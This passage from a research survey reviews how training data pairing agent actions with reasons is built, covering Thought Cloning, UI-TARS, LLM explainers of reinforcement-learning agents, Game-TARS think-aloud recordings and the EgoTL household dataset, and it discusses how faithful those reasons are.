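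BabyAI comes with a solver that can complete any mission by following hand-written rules. As it works, it tracks its current goal and the goal's purpose. Hu and Clune wrote rules that turn this internal state into a short sentence, so a solver about to open a red door and look into the next room produces the thought "open red door to explore". If the mission requires opening that door, the solver makes the same movements but the thought states a different purpose. One thought usually covers several actions; in one published trajectory, "explore unseen area" lasts from step 7 to step 12. Hu and Clune generated a million trajectories this way and mixed in occasional random thoughts and actions to make the data less tidy.

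These thoughts are faithful to the solver by construction, because they state the goal it was pursuing when it chose the action. None of the human datasets has this guarantee. But the method only works for a program whose goals are explicit enough to translate into words, and someone who already has a perfect solver rarely needs to train another agent.

The trained network has two parts. A thought generator receives the mission $m$, the observations so far $o_{\le t}$ and its earlier thoughts $th_{<t}$, and writes the next thought. An action generator receives the mission, the observations and the current thought $th_t$, and picks an action $a_t$. Training adjusts the weights of both parts, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_l$, to minimise

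$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\alpha\log\pi_{\theta_u}(th_t\mid m,o_{\le t},th_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_l}(a_t\mid m,o_{\le t},th_t)\right]$$

The first term is large when the network gives a low probability to the solver's thought, and the second is large when it gives a low probability to the solver's action. Hu and Clune set $\alpha$ to 2, which doubles the weight of the thought term.

Readable reasons helped Hu and Clune repair an agent. In an earlier version, the action generator trained only on the solver's correct thoughts. One agent from that version decided to pick up a blue box at step 53 and was still trying at step 2,880, when its time ran out. Hu and Clune found the cause by reading the agent's thoughts. In the later version, the action generator started training with the solver's thoughts, which they gradually replaced with the network's own.

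| What the network learned from | Trajectories | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Actions only, with a larger network | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Actions only, in the two-part network | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thoughts and actions | 1 million | 96.2% |

Hu and Clune consider the third row the closest control because it has almost the same design as the full system. But it did far worse than ordinary imitation, which suggests that the two-part network is hard to train without thoughts. Compared with the second row, which is a tougher baseline, adding thoughts cut the failure rate from 7.3 to 3.8 per cent.

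The advantage over ordinary imitation grew when missions were longer or more complicated than those in training. When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, the agent completed nearly every mission, even the hardest, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong goal. Its own thoughts also mentioned nearly every action other than movement before it acted. In another test, stopping the agent whenever its thoughts mentioned a forbidden action, such as touching a red object, prevented almost all violations.

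Hu and Clune expect the method to "truly shine" with online videos of people thinking out loud as they act. Those videos are a much harder case than BabyAI because the BabyAI solver has a relevant thought at every step, while a narrator's remarks may come late or not at all. Adding random noise to the training data doesn't test either problem, and Hu and Clune acknowledge that it does not perfectly simulate noisy captions. They also warn that agents could learn "false yet persuasive rationalizations" from people.

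### Fitting a thought to a known action

Recordings of people have no internal state to translate. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, describe an agent that operates computers and phones from screenshots. They had many recordings of people completing tasks, each a series of screenshots and actions such as clicks, scrolls and typed text. To add thoughts, they first gave a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) the task, the earlier steps, the current screenshot $o_n$ and the action the person took, $a_n$:

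$$t_n = \text{VLM}(\text{task}, \text{earlier steps}, o_n, a_n)$$

The prompt encouraged deliberate reasoning, such as breaking the task into parts, checking progress or noticing an error. A person who clicks a familiar button out of habit may do none of this, but the dataset would still contain a careful thought for that click.

The greater risk comes from including $a_n$ in the input. Someone choosing between three similar flights might pick the third because a friend is on it. The model has no information about the friend but has to explain the click, so it might write that the third flight has the best schedule. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that giving the model the action in advance may bias the thought to fit it, so that the two match only superficially.

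A bad thought of this kind can also mislead the agent that trains on it. A working agent has to write its thought before it chooses an action. If its training examples contain claims that only make sense once the choice is known, it learns to make such claims without evidence. NVIDIA's labelling rules for driving help prevent a similar problem by limiting annotators to causes visible before the decision.

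### What a matching action proves

For a second round of thoughts, Qin and colleagues hid the recorded action. An early version of UI-TARS received the task, the earlier steps and the screenshot, and generated several pairs of a thought $\hat{t}_i$ and an action $\hat{a}_i$. The researchers selected a pair whose action matched the person's:

$$(\hat{t}_i, \hat{a}_i) \sim \text{UI-TARS}_{\text{early}}(\text{task}, \text{earlier steps}, o_n), \qquad \text{keep if } \hat{a}_i = a_n$$

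In an invented example, the task is to book the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday. The screen lists Friday's flights by departure time, and the person clicked the "Sort" menu. The model makes three attempts.

| Thought | Action | Matches? | Is the thought sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These are in order of departure. I'll sort them by price." | Click "Sort" | Yes | Yes |
| "I can set a maximum price to find the cheapest one." | Click "Filter" | No | Yes |
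| "These are Thursday's flights. This menu will let me change the date." | Click "Sort" | Yes | No, the date is already right and the menu doesn't change it |

The first and third attempts both qualify. The method discards the second because the person happened to do something else, even though it is a reasonable way to do the task. Qin and colleagues say that this method ensures the reasoning "aligns causally with the chosen action", but the third attempt shows that a match doesn't guarantee this.

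Lucky matches are more common when there are few actions to choose from. Frogger's frog can hop in four directions. A model that ignored its own thoughts and hopped at random would match the recorded move a quarter of the time. In three attempts, its chance of at least one match would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \approx 0.58$$

Random clicks on a crowded screen would rarely match the right action, but many screens have one obvious button, and a model may well press it regardless of what it has just written. Allowing more attempts also gives unsound thoughts more chances to be accepted, especially at difficult steps where the model seldom finds the right action.

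The filter should still improve the data. Suppose half the model's thoughts are sound, and that sound thoughts lead to the recorded action 80 per cent of the time and unsound ones 25 per cent. The share of sound thoughts among the matches is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.25} \approx 0.76$$

On these made-up figures, filtering would raise the share of sound thoughts from a half to about three quarters.

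Trained agents also take right actions after wrong thoughts. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested UI-TARS and two other phone-operating agents on three benchmarks. They used another model to infer which action each thought implied, given the screenshot and history. They called it a reasoning gap when the agent took the correct action after a thought that implied a different one, and an execution gap when the thought implied the correct action but the agent did something else. They found that both mismatches were widespread and that execution gaps were more common.

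This check is stricter than matching actions alone, but it would still accept the thought about Thursday's flights, because that thought implies clicking "Sort". The model that interprets the thoughts also has the screenshot, so it may sometimes work out the correct action without the thought. Both problems would make Dong and colleagues undercount unsound thoughts.

Even when a thought from this process is sound, an early version of UI-TARS generated it as a reason for the action, so it doesn't record what the person was thinking. This may be an advantage for training a later version of the agent, since the reason comes from the same kind of system, but it is unclear whether the reason caused even the model's own action.

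Qin and colleagues also tested whether thoughts help the agent act. They prompted one trained model, UI-TARS-7B, either to write a thought before each action or to act directly. On three benchmarks similar to its training data, thoughts made the model slightly less accurate when it had one attempt at each step, and it sometimes reasoned about objects that weren't on the screen. With 16 or 64 attempts, it did better with thoughts. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks with no corresponding training data, thoughts helped considerably even with a single attempt. Hu and Clune had also found the largest benefit in unfamiliar situations. But none of these tests compares the filtered thoughts with the ones written for known actions, so the benefit of the filter remains unmeasured.

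### Explaining an agent from its behaviour

UI-TARS and the Thought Cloning agent write thoughts as they act, but many agents produce no words. A language model could explain such an agent without any training on human explanations, but without some information about the agent's policy, it could only guess at a sensible motive.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, watch an agent act in many situations and fit a decision tree to imitate its behaviour. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. To explain one action, they follow the tree's questions for that situation, translate the answers into text and give them to GPT-4 with a description of the environment and a few examples. For example, if the answers were that the agent, an engineer, is in a room and that the room contains rubble, GPT-4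 would have to use those facts to explain the agent's decision to clear the rubble.

They tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, in which an engineer removes rubble and a medic heals victims. Thirty-two people compared explanations for ten actions. They significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to template-based sentences containing the same information. They showed no preference for a human expert's explanations over GPT-4's, but that doesn't establish that the two were equally good. Participants also judged how helpful an explanation seemed, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

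In a second, more direct test of accuracy, Zhang and colleagues counted false statements and unfounded assumptions in 30 explanations, ten for each of three policies. GPT-4 made significantly fewer of these errors when given the tree's answers than when given five random examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about the policy.

One of the three policies always went north. A decision tree fitted to this agent needs no questions, so one could truthfully explain that the agent goes north whatever the situation. The Frogger network could not have learned this because it had no information about the policy. The tree is still only an approximation, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the agent "may have reasoned with" its rules.

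### Prompting, tree search and fine-tuning compared

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison of language models as explainers in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on two simple physics tasks. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft safely on a pad.

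Their explainers also received information from inside the agent. For each action, a method called integrated gradients estimated how much each feature of the situation, such as the lander's angle or speed, had contributed to the choice. The researchers compared three ways of turning this into an explanation:

- With chain-of-thought prompting, a language model received the situation, the action, the feature scores and an account of the task's physics, then reasoned step by step to an explanation.
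- With tree search, the model criticised and rewrote its explanation four times and scored each version, and the software returned the version with the highest score.
- With fine-tuning, the model first trained on 500 example explanations for each task. Another model, o1-preview, had written these, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

The researchers marked explanations for 15 situations per task and averaged the marks over three runs. For soundness, an explanation got 2 if it correctly described the effect of the action and how this served the agent's goal, 1 if it was vague or incomplete, and 0 if it contained a mistake. A typical mistake in Lunar Lander was to claim that the left engine corrects a tilt to the right, when it corrects a tilt to the left.

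| Model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

These are the soundness marks for Lunar Lander. In Cartpole, which is simpler, all three fine-tuned models got full marks. Tree search was best for GPT-4o, but the two smaller models gained much more from fine-tuning. With only 15 situations, the differences between the three fine-tuned models don't mean much.

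The improvement from fine-tuning is impressive for so few examples, but those examples came from a model that explained every test situation perfectly. The result shows that a small model can learn to explain a simple task from a much stronger one. A stronger model also helped tree search, raising LLaMA 8B's mark from 1.00 to 2.00 when DeepSeek R1 did the criticising and scoring. Belouadah and colleagues didn't train any model on human explanations, so we can't tell from this study whether human or model explanations are the better source.

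They also rated "fidelity", meaning whether an explanation mentions the features with the highest scores. This is narrower than what other researchers call faithfulness, because the scores are only estimates of what influenced the agent. The models had these scores in their input, so a high rating partly reflects accurate copying. Still, an explanation that names the right features is based on the agent's own calculation.

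Manual marking is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues tested whether three language models could do it by majority vote. The models identified 66 per cent of the unsound Lunar Lander explanations but gave full marks to more than 18 per cent of them. They identified one of the 12 explanations that human markers had rated partly sound. The abstract gives a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.77, but the results table gives 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity. The higher figure may include a later test with deliberately spoiled explanations, which the models caught more often. If a team uses language models this way to clean a synthetic dataset, some unsound explanations will probably get full marks and remain in it.

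### Imitating students who think aloud

If language models could imitate think-aloud speech, researchers might not need to record people. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested such imitation with 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next remark, given either the student's previous remark alone or that remark plus the problem, the student's earlier answers and the tutor's feedback.

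GPT-4.1's remarks were longer than the students' and had more elaborate sentences. The researchers also measured how close each remark was in meaning to what came before it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' with the short context and 0.44 higher with the full one, so the added context made its remarks less like the students'. After a student said "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a multi-step solution of the whole problem, and it responded similarly to "Let's get the second hint".

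The model's remarks had little in common with what the students said next, with an average similarity of 0.16 for the short context and 0.19 for the full one. This result is harder to interpret because Borchers and colleagues don't report how similar two students' remarks would be at the same point. People thinking aloud are unpredictable, so another student might also have scored low. The finding about excessive coherence is stronger because it compares both the model's and the students' remarks with the same preceding material.

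The paper's description of these models as "confident" refers to a separate task, in which GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36 per cent of steps. The model's average estimate was 69 per cent with the short context and 83 per cent with the full one, and its estimates distinguished successful steps from failed ones barely better than chance. When it had to answer yes or no instead, it predicted success on 42 and 56 per cent of steps respectively, so part of the overconfidence depends on how the question is asked.

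Borchers and colleagues found the same general pattern with a smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B. They suggest this is because language models learn mainly from polished, expert-written solutions and don't have the limited working memory that makes people's speech fragmentary, but they didn't test either explanation. They also used only one dataset and deliberately simple prompts, with no fine-tuning, so better imitation may well be possible.

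Agents can learn from unrealistic thoughts. Thought Cloning worked with sentences no person would say, and a clear plan may teach an agent more than "Two atoms" would. The chemistry study measured resemblance to students and didn't train an agent on either kind of speech, so its results matter more for a dataset meant to show how people think. Synthetic rationales of this kind would leave out much of the hesitation and confusion, and checking them against recorded actions, as UI-TARS does, wouldn't put it back. *Game-TARS* mixes synthetic reasons with spoken ones. Borchers and colleagues expect that realistic imitation will probably require fine-tuning on real think-aloud recordings, which would still mean collecting human speech first.

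## Game-TARS: spoken reasons from 500 games as training data

ByteDance's Seed team collected think-aloud speech for Game-TARS, an agent it announced in October 2025. The team lists recordings from 500 games, whereas the reasoning data for *Lumine* covers only the first hour of one game.

The Frogger network explained moves that somebody else had chosen. Game-TARS has no separate explanation model, because the network that writes the thoughts also plays the game. At each step $t$ it receives the current picture $o_t$ and a memory of the game so far, $h_t$. It can write a thought $r_t$, and then it picks an action $a_t$:

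$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy and $\theta$ is its weights, which training adjusts. The team collected speech to make the agent play better and didn't test whether the thoughts were faithful or whether readers found them convincing. For this purpose, a thought is good if it leads to the right action, even if no player ever had it.

### Why ByteDance stopped adding thoughts afterwards

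The team's claim that nobody can accurately reconstruct a player's thoughts rests on two earlier ByteDance papers. In one, Qin and colleagues warned that thoughts written for a known action may match it only superficially. The other, *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), describes an agent that operates computers and provides more direct evidence. In a pilot study, the agent's developers added reasoning to actions they had already recorded. They call the attempt ineffective but give no sample size, score or example, so other researchers can't judge how badly it failed or why.

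Game-TARS switched to having annotators think aloud, with recording software on their own computers. Some were experts demonstrating complex tasks, and others were novices working out unfamiliar tasks through trial and error or web searches. On Ericsson and Simon's theory, the novices probably had more to report.

Both ByteDance projects took the idea from Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), who needed detailed descriptions of photographs for *Molmo and PixMo*. People who type captions tend to mention only a few obvious things. When Deitke and colleagues had annotators speak for 60 to 90 seconds instead, they gave far more detail in less time. The finished captions averaged 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO, a widely used caption dataset. The recordings also proved that annotators hadn't copied their answers from a language model.

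However, a photograph is much easier to talk about than a game, because it doesn't change while the person speaks and there is no decision to explain. The captions are good evidence that speech is a quick way to get detailed text, but not that speech captures the reasons for actions.

### From a recording to training examples

The Game-TARS pipeline has seven main steps:

1. A program records the screen, the player's voice, and the mouse and keyboard signals at the same time.
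2. Players say what they are thinking as they play, and must cover at least three key moments per minute.
3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio.
4. A language model removes noise from the transcript and makes it more logically consistent.
5. Software corrects the timing of the actions by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen.
6. It merges everything the player pressed or moved between two frames into one action. If the player did nothing, it records a "no-op".
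7. It moves each thought to the later action that best fits its meaning.

The thoughts were deliberately sparse. At the agent's speed, a minute of play contains 600 to 1,200 actions, so three thoughts per minute is as few as one for every 200 to 400 actions.

The quota may affect what players say. Liu and colleagues asked their ARC-AGI-3 players to voice everything, but Game-TARS players have to decide which moments are important enough to mention, and they may have to think of something to say in an uneventful minute. Ericsson and Simon class reports that select certain thoughts as Level 3, the kind most likely to change behaviour. Game-TARS had no silent comparison group, so nobody can tell whether reporting changed how people played.

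The format also requires every trajectory to begin with a planning thought and end with a summary. The team doesn't explain who writes these if the player said nothing suitable.

### How a late key press teaches the wrong lesson

Small delays in the recording system made the logged actions lag behind the pictures. A fraction of a second sounds harmless, but it can ruin the training data. Here is an invented example from a running game:

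| Time | On the screen | What the player does | Action in the uncorrected log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The runner reaches the edge of a gap | Presses jump | None |
| 100 ms | The runner is in the air | Nothing | Jump |
| 200 ms | The runner is over the gap | Nothing | None |

In the uncorrected log, the jump appears next to a picture of a runner who has already jumped. A model trained on many such rows learns to answer "jump" when the runner is in the air. It would score well on recordings, because the picture already shows the jump. In a live game, the runner leaves the ground only if the agent presses the key. The agent would see a runner on the ground and do nothing, and the runner would fall into the gap.

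An inverse dynamics model infers an action from its effects. The fault resembles the hindsight problem in driving data.

The software corrects the log's timing by comparing the logged mouse movements with the cursor's position in the video. If the cursor moves 40 pixels to the right between two frames and the log has that movement one frame later, the log is one frame late. This lets the software match each action to the frame in which the player made it.

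The team describes the correction as complete but doesn't report how much error remained. Many games also hide the cursor while the player controls a character. A delay measured in a menu might still apply a minute later, but the team doesn't say whether it reused menu measurements for these games.

Inferring past actions is useful training when it is kept separate from playing. In a later stage, the team shows the model two consecutive frames and asks which action led from the first to the second, so that the model learns what each key does.

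Repetition creates another shortcut. Since players mostly repeat their last action, a model can predict most actions by copying. The team therefore gave repeated actions less weight in training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t \log P(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t-1}$$

$H_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$, and $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row with the same action. The first step of a key press counts fully, and each later step counts half as much as the one before, so a key held for ten steps counts about as much as two new actions.

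This weighting lowered a model's accuracy on all recorded actions from 59 to 47 per cent but raised its accuracy on actions that differed from the previous one from 12 to 39 per cent. Success in combat tasks rose from 14.5 to 22.2 per cent, while success in tasks such as exploring and handling objects rose by little more than one percentage point. The weighting matters for spoken reasons too, because a player's decisions are more likely to show up where her actions change than where she keeps holding a key.

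### What cleaning and moving the thoughts can remove

Suppose a player says "I need to heal", fights for four more seconds and then opens her inventory. Moving the remark to the moment she opens the inventory makes a clear training example, because the agent learns to write the thought just before it acts. But the dataset no longer shows that she planned to heal four seconds earlier, during the fight.

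Moving thoughts forward works less well when the player acts before she speaks. In a fast game she may jump and only then say "that gap was wider than I thought". If the software attaches this remark to her next jump, the remark becomes the reason for a different action. The team doesn't report how the software chooses the best match, how far it can move a thought or how often it does so. The Frogger researchers avoided the problem by stopping the game after every hop.

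The language model's clean-up may remove more. A player might say, "Left, no, wait, that's lava, um, okay, go right." A tidy version would be "I'll go right to avoid the lava." The tidy version is probably better for teaching an agent to play, but it leaves out that the player first meant to go left and noticed the lava only just in time, which a researcher studying human decisions would want to know. An instruction to improve logical consistency could also lead the model to fix reasons that didn't make sense or didn't match what the player did next.

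The UI-TARS-2 developers went further and used software to vary the wording and "enrich reasoning chains", which presumably adds steps that the annotator never spoke. Neither ByteDance paper publishes raw transcripts beside the edited ones, so readers can't check how much the editing changed.

Game-TARS could have kept both the raw and the tidied transcripts. Deitke and colleagues also had a language model tidy their transcripts, but they trained on both versions, with a prompt specifying which style the model should produce.

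### What the 127 billion tokens contain

The team lists five kinds of data:

| Data | Tokens | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Play with spoken thoughts | 127 billion | 500 |
| Play with synthetic thoughts | 45 billion | 50 |
| Play with actions only | 61 billion | 50 |
| Agents doing research, programming and computer tasks | Over 20 billion | None |
| General material, such as captions and questions about images | 200 billion | None |

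So the team kept a good deal of after-the-fact reasoning despite objecting to it. These figures also count every token in a trajectory, including the pictures and the actions, so we can't conclude from them that the model learned from nearly three times as much spoken reasoning as synthetic reasoning.

By a rough calculation, speech must be a small share of the 127 billion tokens. The main stage of training used about 20,000 hours of play. If players had talked without a break at 150 words a minute, they would have produced 180 million words, or perhaps 250 million tokens, which is about 0.2 per cent of the total. Some of the speech may have been in Chinese, since the agent's Minecraft prompt asks for thoughts in that language, but this wouldn't change the estimate much.

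Pictures take up much of the rest. They account for 208 billion of the 526 billion tokens in the main stage, although the team gives no separate figure for the think-aloud recordings. Actions also take up a lot of space. In one of the team's tests, the agent used an average of 22 tokens per step when it wrote no thoughts. At ten steps a second, that is almost 800,000 tokens an hour, compared with about 12,500 for an hour of nonstop talking.

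The number of games is uncertain. The team's summary of the training stages lists about 100 games for the main stage and about 500 for a shorter stage afterwards. The shorter stage used only 40 billion tokens, so it can't have included all 127 billion tokens of think-aloud data. The 500 may count both stages together, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

### Replacing the players' thoughts

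During post-training, the later stage, the team found two faults in the thoughts. Both spoken and synthetic thoughts were often too abstract to determine the next action. Some players had also stopped playing to talk, so much of their reasoning was paired with "no-op" actions. An agent that learns from such examples may think about an enemy and then stand still. The players' pauses are the slowing that Ericsson and Simon predicted, and they become part of the training data.

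To correct this, the team first had Game-TARS predict the recorded actions without writing any thoughts, and assumed that a thought was needed wherever it failed. The team then had the model write new thoughts for those steps and kept only those that led to the player's action, much as UI-TARS did. Afterwards, the team merged repeated thoughts, had a language model rewrite the rest more concisely, and adjusted how often they appeared.

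Choosing the difficult steps excludes most of the actions that a model could get right by copying the previous one, so a bad thought is less likely to pass by luck. But a step that the model can't predict isn't necessarily one the player thought hard about. If her finger slipped, the procedure could select the slip as a critical decision and keep a sensible reason for it.

The thoughts this procedure produces are synthetic rationales, because the model wrote the reason for each action the player took. The player's own words may have influenced that reason through earlier training, but the example no longer includes them.

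The agent's published thoughts are fluent but rather repetitive, and some still don't match the action beside them. At the start of a flying game, it writes of the obstacles ahead, "I need to quickly adjust the direction to avoid them", and then does nothing. In a driving game, it twice writes that it should return to the middle lane while pressing only the accelerator. The team left out some of the steps, so the agent may have steered a moment later. Even so, a person who read these thoughts as explanations would be puzzled by its next action.

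Game-TARS uses its thoughts for more than choosing the next action. When a step is too old for short-term memory, the system deletes the picture and keeps the thought as a note. These notes can cover more than 2,000 steps. They can influence later play, which the Frogger sentences never could, but they can also preserve a mistake.

### Thinking never, always or at selected moments

The team compared how the agent played when it wrote no thoughts, wrote one at every step, or decided for itself when to write one.

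| | No thinking | Constant thinking | Selective thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, tasks completed | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| Doom, average reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Racing game, time to first checkpoint | 12.4 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |
| 2048, score | 445 | 986 | 924 |
| Average tokens per step | 22 | 68 | 37 |

Selective thinking worked best in Minecraft and the racing game. In Doom, a fast shooting game, the agent did best without thinking. In 2048, a puzzle about sliding and combining numbered tiles, it did best when it thought before every move, although selective thinking came close.

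In both Minecraft and Doom, the agent did worse when it thought constantly than when it didn't think. The team blames the delay caused by thinking and, more importantly, false beliefs. The agent would write that it had already reached a goal, and then stop trying. Delay can't have affected the racing game, because the software paused the web games while the agent computed its next action.

The pattern is plausible, since people also think more over a puzzle than in a gunfight. But the team doesn't report margins of error or the number of runs for these scores, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

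It is also unclear whether the agent without thoughts was trained separately or was the same model instructed to skip them. If it was the same model, it had already trained on the think-aloud data, so the comparison measures only the value of writing thoughts during play.

### The missing test of spoken reasons

In Minecraft, one version of Game-TARS outperformed the best earlier agents in the comparison. It completed 72.0 per cent of tasks that involved exploring and handling objects (compared with 42.1 per cent), 55.4 per cent of tasks in menus (compared with 36.7) and 66.1 per cent of combat tasks (compared with 31.9). The paper's abstract describes this as about twice the previous success rate, which is true only of combat.

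The paper doesn't test spoken reasons separately from synthetic ones, so these results don't show how much the think-aloud data helped.

One experiment comes fairly close to testing whether spoken thoughts help. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42 to 65 per cent. The full collection has only 106 billion tokens of game data without spoken thoughts. If the experiment drew on that collection without repeating any data, nearly half of the added material must have included speech. But the added data also brought new games, pictures and actions, any of which could explain the improvement.

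The team may have had the models for a better test. In early experiments, it trained in stages, first on actions alone, then adding synthetic thoughts, and then spoken ones. Comparing the model before and after the last stage would have given at least a rough estimate of the effect of spoken thoughts, though the extra gameplay would have complicated the comparison. The team reports only that training in stages hurt the final result, and that it mixed all the data together instead.

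A cleaner test would train three models on the same pictures and actions from one set of think-aloud recordings. One model would also be trained on the players' words, another on synthetic thoughts at the same moments, and the third on neither. Any difference in play would then come from the thoughts.

Outsiders can't run this test on ByteDance's recordings, because the paper announces no release of the data. On the Hugging Face page for *Game-TARS*, someone asked about plans to open-source the project. A developer replied that Game-TARS builds on a proprietary commercial model, and that the team planned to reproduce it on an open one if the performance was good enough. The developer didn't mention the recordings, and the page had no linked dataset in November 2025.

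The gameplay data that other groups have released doesn't fill this gap. The *NitroGen* dataset, built by NVIDIA and its university partners, covers 40,000 hours of public gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games, but it pairs the video only with actions that software extracted from it. The ARC-AGI-3 recordings of Liu and colleagues are public and include speech, but they contain only as many actions as Game-TARS would take in less than four hours of play.

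## Household tasks and online shopping: asking for the reason at the moment of action

Game-TARS players chose when to speak, and software later moved each remark to the action it seemed to fit. Two smaller datasets link remarks to actions during recording. In EgoTL, people doing household tasks announce each step before they take it. In OPeRA, a pop-up occasionally asks online shoppers why they just clicked on something.

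### Saying each step before taking it

Liu and colleagues (not the group behind the ARC-AGI-3 recordings) released EgoTL in April 2026. Fifty volunteers from the University of Minnesota and Texas A&M University wore camera glasses or a head-mounted phone and recorded 400 episodes of two to four minutes each, covering more than 100 household tasks. They all passed a short English test, then practised on example tasks until they could reliably state their intentions in complete sentences.

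An episode goes like this:

1. The volunteer names the task, for example getting a bottle of milk.
2. She states her plan, which might be to go to the kitchen, open the fridge and pick up the milk.
3. She says which room she is in.
4. She announces each movement and only then makes it, using phrases such as "I am turning left" or "I am closing the lid".
5. At some point she runs into an obstacle that wasn't in her plan, and says how she will deal with it before she does so.

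Once the tasks are over and everything is back in its place, an annotator films a two-minute tour of the rooms and storage spaces. The researchers use the tour to test whether a model can plan a route through a home it has already seen.

A speech-recognition program, WhisperX, transcribes each recording and gives a start and end time for every word. A silence of more than two seconds marks the boundary between two clips. The words also determine each clip's label. "I am turning left" makes it a navigation clip, while a phrase such as "I am closing the lid" makes it a manipulation clip. When someone walks straight ahead, the researchers estimate the camera's position ten times a second and add up the distances between successive positions:

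$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_{i-1} \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the camera's position in metres at picture $i$, and $L$ is the distance walked. This label comes entirely from the video, not from what the volunteer said.

Time alignment is therefore much easier than in Game-TARS, though a pause can still separate a reason from its action. If a clip contains reasoning but no command, the researchers either treat it as non-action narration or merge it into the previous clip. Merging could attach a reason for the next action to the previous one. The paper also says the researchers attach reasoning to the first clip where it becomes relevant, but doesn't explain how the two rules work together.

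Only some of the clips contain reasons. Volunteers mostly give them in the opening plan and when something forces them to change it. The rest of the time, they say what they are about to do. "I am turning left" works as a reason only if the listener knows the plan and knows that the kitchen is on the left.

### Three accounts of a biscuit box

To show what speech adds, Liu and colleagues compare three descriptions of someone putting a biscuit box in a fridge.

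| Description | Length | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption by a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 52 words | The walk to the kitchen, a search for "a suitable spot" in the fridge, a check that the door is shut | The door of the room, both turns |
| A person's description afterwards | 33 words | The door of the room, one turn, the actions at the fridge | The plan, the second turn, any reason |
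| The volunteer's speech | 97 words | The plan, both turns, which hand she used, why she opened the door of the room | Any search for a spot or check of the door |

The model's caption sounds the most thoughtful of the three about the fridge, but it includes a search and a check that the volunteer didn't mention. She may have done both, or the model may have added what people usually do.

The volunteer gives one explicit reason, saying she opened the door "Because it blocks my way". Anyone watching the video could have worked that out. Her plan is more valuable because she stated it before she moved, and no later observer could be sure of it. Liu and colleagues also give a hypothetical example in which a person finds a chair in her path and says she had meant to walk straight on but will move the chair first. Describing this later, she would probably say only that she moved the chair and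 continued, leaving out her change of plan.

The biscuit box is a single example, and the paper doesn't say what instructions the writer of the later description received. Someone told to include the plan, every turn and a reason for each action would presumably have written more than 33 words. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of speaking during the task from the effect of asking for more detail.

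### What 14 earlier video datasets contain

Liu and colleagues include a table of what 14 earlier first-person video datasets provide. None is marked as providing chains of reasoning. Six are listed with "post-hoc" narration, meaning it was added afterwards, and two with real-time narration. The other six have no entry for narration.

"Post-hoc" covers several practices. For *Ego4D* (2021), two annotators who weren't in the video each described clips of up to five minutes, as if to a friend who couldn't see them. For the original EPIC-KITCHENS dataset, described in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), participants filmed every kitchen visit for three days, then watched the videos and narrated their own actions into a recorder. The researchers chose speech because it was faster than typing, which made participants more willing to narrate.

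Two entries in the table need qualifying. *HD-EPIC* (2025) asked participants to watch their own videos and say what they did, and also how and why when relevant, so the dataset contains some reasons, although people gave them afterwards. The table also lists *Ego-Exo4D* (2023) as post-hoc, but the paper describes a round of "narrate-and-act" recordings in which participants talked about their own actions. In one example, a dancer counts out her steps. Liu and colleagues may still be right that none of the 14 datasets has spoken reasoning throughout a task, but it would be too strong to say that earlier datasets had no reasons.

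Narration after the fact can also capture the options a person rejected. *EgoTools* (2026), a dataset about tool use published five months after EgoTL, has people watch the video and explain why they or the person on screen chose a particular tool. The guidelines encourage them to name a relevant alternative. EgoTL's volunteers only have to announce what they are going to do, so they rarely have reason to mention an option they rejected.

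### What training on EgoTL improved

The researchers turned the recordings into questions about six skills. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, on about 1,200 questions with answers, then tested it on 100 other task videos from 15 scenes.

| Skill | Most common answer every time | Qwen 7B before training | Best other model | Qwen 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
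| Planning from the filmed tour | 38% | 47.7% | 61.4% (Qwen 32B) | 69.6% |
| Choosing an action in a cluttered scene | 31% | 32.0% | 67.9% (GPT-5) | 75.0% |
| Predicting the next action | 42% | 48.0% | 52.8% (InternVL 3 38B) | 57.1% |
| Recognising an action | 40% | 56.3% | 71.0% (InternVL 2.5 38B) | 71.3% |
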